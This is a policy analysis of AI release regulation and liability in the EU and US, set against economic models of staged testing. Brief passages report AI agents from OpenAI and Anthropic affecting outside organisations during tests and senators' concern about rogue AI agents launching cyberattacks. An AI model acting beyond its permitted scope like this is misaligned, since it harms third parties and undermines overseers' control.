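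Article 60 says that developers "may" test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, and Recital 141 presents this as a benefit that speeds up development. A test can last six months and be extended once for another six. Participants must generally consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The authorities have to approve the plan, but in many cases it counts as approved if they don't respond within 30 days.

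These are reasonable conditions for a beta test, but only developers that choose to run one have to meet them. In the worked example, a developer without liability gains 8 per user by releasing its system at once, so it would have no reason to apply.

### Self-assessment and early sales

Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the July law delayed this duty as well. The duty now begins on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as education and hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Many of the technical standards that developers would have to follow are still unfinished.

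For most stand-alone uses, developers will assess their own systems. The only stand-alone systems that may need an outside assessor are certain biometric ones, such as those that identify people by their faces. This arrangement is closer to the uniform safety standard in Shavell's model than to a regulator's approval, because it includes no trial on a limited group of users, and for most systems no official decides whether the results are good enough.

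The delay also gives developers a reason to start selling just before each deadline. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless it significantly changes the design. The maker of a grading tutor could therefore avoid the assessment by launching in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Staged testing, by contrast, is meant to hold back a wide release until evidence arrives. The exemption may not last long in practice, since developers often change AI products.

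The Act's bans are closer to the limits that Guerreiro and colleagues describe, because a ban is a limit of zero users. However, the bans apply without prior testing, and good test results cannot lift them. The July law added a ban on systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If the developer did not intend the system for that purpose, the ban applies only when such output is foreseeable and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. This condition is much like a negligence rule, except that officials can enforce it without waiting for a victim to sue.

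### Release first, withdrawal later

General-purpose models don't need approval before release in Europe. The AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, look for weaknesses through adversarial tests, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers run the tests themselves and then decide whether to release the model. The tests are a form of red-teaming, so they reveal little about harm from ordinary use.

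The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers only on August 2, 2026, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). About three weeks later, the Commission asked several developers for details of their safety practices. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

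Europe therefore has something like the second stage of the two-stage rule, but not the first. To see the value of each stage in the worked example, suppose the developer faces no liability, the two periods count equally, and a trial on one of the nine households would reveal the truth.

| What the regulator can do | Society's result if withdrawal ends the harm | Society's result if nobody can undo a release |
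|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −90 | −90 |
| Order a withdrawal after a wide release | −18 | −90 |
| Require a trial, then permit or forbid wide release | +22 | +14 |

For a reversible release, the power to order a withdrawal improves society's result by 72, and a limit on the first release would add another 40. For an irreversible release, the power to withdraw does not improve the result, while the initial limit improves it by 104. The European arrangement therefore suits a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers better than a model whose weights anyone can download.

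These figures assume that the regulator learns the truth and acts on it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the Act is enough to deal with autonomous AI agents. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised its enforcement and says companies are not doing enough to keep control of their models. The Commission is also looking into incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic affected outside organisations during tests. These tests took place before any release that an approval rule would have covered.

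### Stricter liability in Europe

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed two laws on liability for AI. According to *The EU is crafting liability laws for A.I. products that cause injuries* (Kahn, 2022), Didier Reynders, then the EU's justice commissioner, believed product liability law needed updating because so much AI software is opaque. One proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

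In *Closing the Gap*, Arenos Karsten (2025) argues that Europe's AI rules focus on preventing harm and give victims little help getting compensation. Some members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, see gaps in the law and have again called for legislation.

The other proposal, a new Product Liability Directive, did become law. The EU adopted it in 2024, and it covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects whether or not they were careless. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The directive also ends member states' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, which the previous law allowed if the cap was at least €70 million.

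Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of liability that clearly covers AI developers in the United States, so Europe will soon have the formally stricter rule. Developers may not pay more in Europe, however, because American juries can add punitive damages, and what a developer expects to pay depends on how often victims sue and how much they win.

The directive also falls well short of the full liability in the two-period model. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses or harm to elections or public trust. Jack's client, for example, could not use it to recover money lost because of ChatGPT's errors. The directive also doesn't require insurance, so a manufacturer without enough money still cannot pay for a catastrophe.

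Manufacturers can also avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence for some products. In the worked example, a developer confident of this defence would again gain 8 per user by releasing a system of unknown harm, as if it faced no liability.

The defence does not protect a developer that avoided looking for defects, because it depends on what anyone could have discovered. A court might decide that a short trial would have revealed the defect, which would give developers a reason to run one. The relevant period also lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product. A company that runs a homework tutor on its own servers could therefore lose the defence when researchers discover the danger, while a company that had given up control of its model might keep it.

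### Disclosure laws in American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

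*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the thinking behind the law. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. The law is meant to produce information for later policies, since acting too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting too long could leave people exposed to serious risks.

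According to the same report, the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have given New York a legal standard for release, though developers would still have applied it themselves. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

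These frameworks rely on plans, disclosure and incident reports and do not require a regulator's approval before release, so they do not closely fit any of the economic models. They supply some of the information that a regulator or a court would need, but do not change who decides on a release or who pays for the harm.

The fines are also small for the largest companies. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's 2025 settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion. A $1 million fine might be enough to make a company file its reports on time, but probably not to make it search hard for problems with its product. Figueroa and colleagues found that a firm investigates its own product only if the regulator can credibly threaten a ban, and SB 53 contains no such threat.

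### Federal promises and proposals

The federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that six companies signed it. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

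The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
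| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have an independent committee of the board meet to check compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards in place, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An audit can show whether a company follows its own rules, but the two-stage rule depends on whether a particular system's expected harm exceeds its benefit. The commitments also don't require companies to wait for the auditor's findings before releasing a system.

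According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force behind these deadlines has also told developers to report incidents. Like California's law, this reporting produces evidence after something has gone wrong.

A federal order of June 2026 comes closer to testing before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that developers can give national security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities. The government cannot use the order to approve or block a release.

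The review could help defenders prepare, but 30 days may be too short. Landolt and colleagues estimated that a defender with a new model needs about ten weeks on average to find one flaw and distribute a fix.

The government has nevertheless restricted models already on sale. The June export-control directive in effect limited who could use Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It was based on a law about foreign access to technology, so it did not depend on the kind of comparison between harm and benefit that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend.

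The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by requiring developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill is closer to required testing than anything in force in Europe for general-purpose models, although its tests would not necessarily involve a limited release to ordinary users.

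Other proposals would widen liability. In the same month, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. In autumn 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models when misuse of the models harms others. The senators argued that this would encourage companies to prevent cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

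Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft proposal to make it easier to sue AI developers. On the same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic risks. The number of such proposals suggests that many lawmakers do not think existing law makes developers pay enough. If the United States has chosen liability, its liability rules are still incomplete.

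### Shields for developers

Other proposals would reduce liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails, and the protection would not cover recklessness.

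Under that bill, Jack's client could sue Jack but not OpenAI. De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that this would encourage Jack to check ChatGPT's advice but give OpenAI less reason to make it accurate. Published information about errors could help, because professionals might then pay more for a reliable system, though not with undiscovered errors.

As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI systems, and would have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage. The bill did not pass that year.

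Both bills resemble proposals to limit liability in return for disclosure or certification. But Henry and colleagues would remove liability only when a regulator controls both launch and withdrawal, and neither bill would create a regulator with those powers. Liability protection on these terms would remove an incentive for safety before regulatory control was in place to replace it.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

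A pilot in Utah comes much closer to the two-stage rule. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from the company Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), supervision loosens as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after it is made. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

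In Utah's first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it, and the state still learns that the system made a mistake. This stage therefore avoids most harm, unlike a trial in the two-period model, which can justify a much larger test. In the worked example, the best test covers 18% of the population when a test on half the population would be certain to produce information. If supervisors could prevent a quarter of the harm without reducing what people learned, the expected cost of each tester would fall from 10 to 5, and the best test would cover half the population, ignoring the supervisors' wages.

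The number of patients is small for a safety test. If physicians found no bad prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If they found none among 500, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for an acne cream, where most mistakes would be mild and treatable, but not for opioids.

The published schedule depends on the number of patients, whereas the two-stage rule would loosen supervision only if the results were good enough. A state could add that condition by examining the errors before approving the next step. The pilot is also an easier case than a general-purpose chatbot, because the main risk falls on patients whom the company can identify and contact. It therefore provides little evidence about how to find harm to strangers.

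### Driverless cars on California's freeways

Guerreiro and colleagues mention American and German test programmes for driverless cars as examples of their policy. California's rules are even closer to that policy because the state requires separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and commercial service, and can withdraw them. In October 2023, it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The state's motor vehicle department also found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

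On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from using driverless cars on freeways. Several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to operate on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026).

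This resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive sandbox, in which a regulator tightens the limit when the evidence is bad. It is more flexible than the second stage in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, where every use does the same harm, so the best decision is to allow all uses or none. California could keep the service in one setting and stop it in another because the incidents involved freeways.

The case also shows an advantage of regulation over liability. The state could act on a warning sign without waiting for a crash. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so no one would have had an injury to sue over. Weil's near-miss damages would not have allowed a suit either, because they also require an injured plaintiff.

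The restriction's effect on safety is harder to judge. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If the same advantage held on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers would cause more injuries. But Waymo gained much of its experience on city streets, and an error by the car is more dangerous at freeway speeds. The two-stage rule would require an estimate of harm on freeways, and a few incidents without collisions are not enough to produce one.

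Even 270 million miles of driving provides little evidence about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatality per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars did no worse than those drivers. To show this for freeways, it would need that many miles on freeways alone, far more than any trial before wide release could provide.
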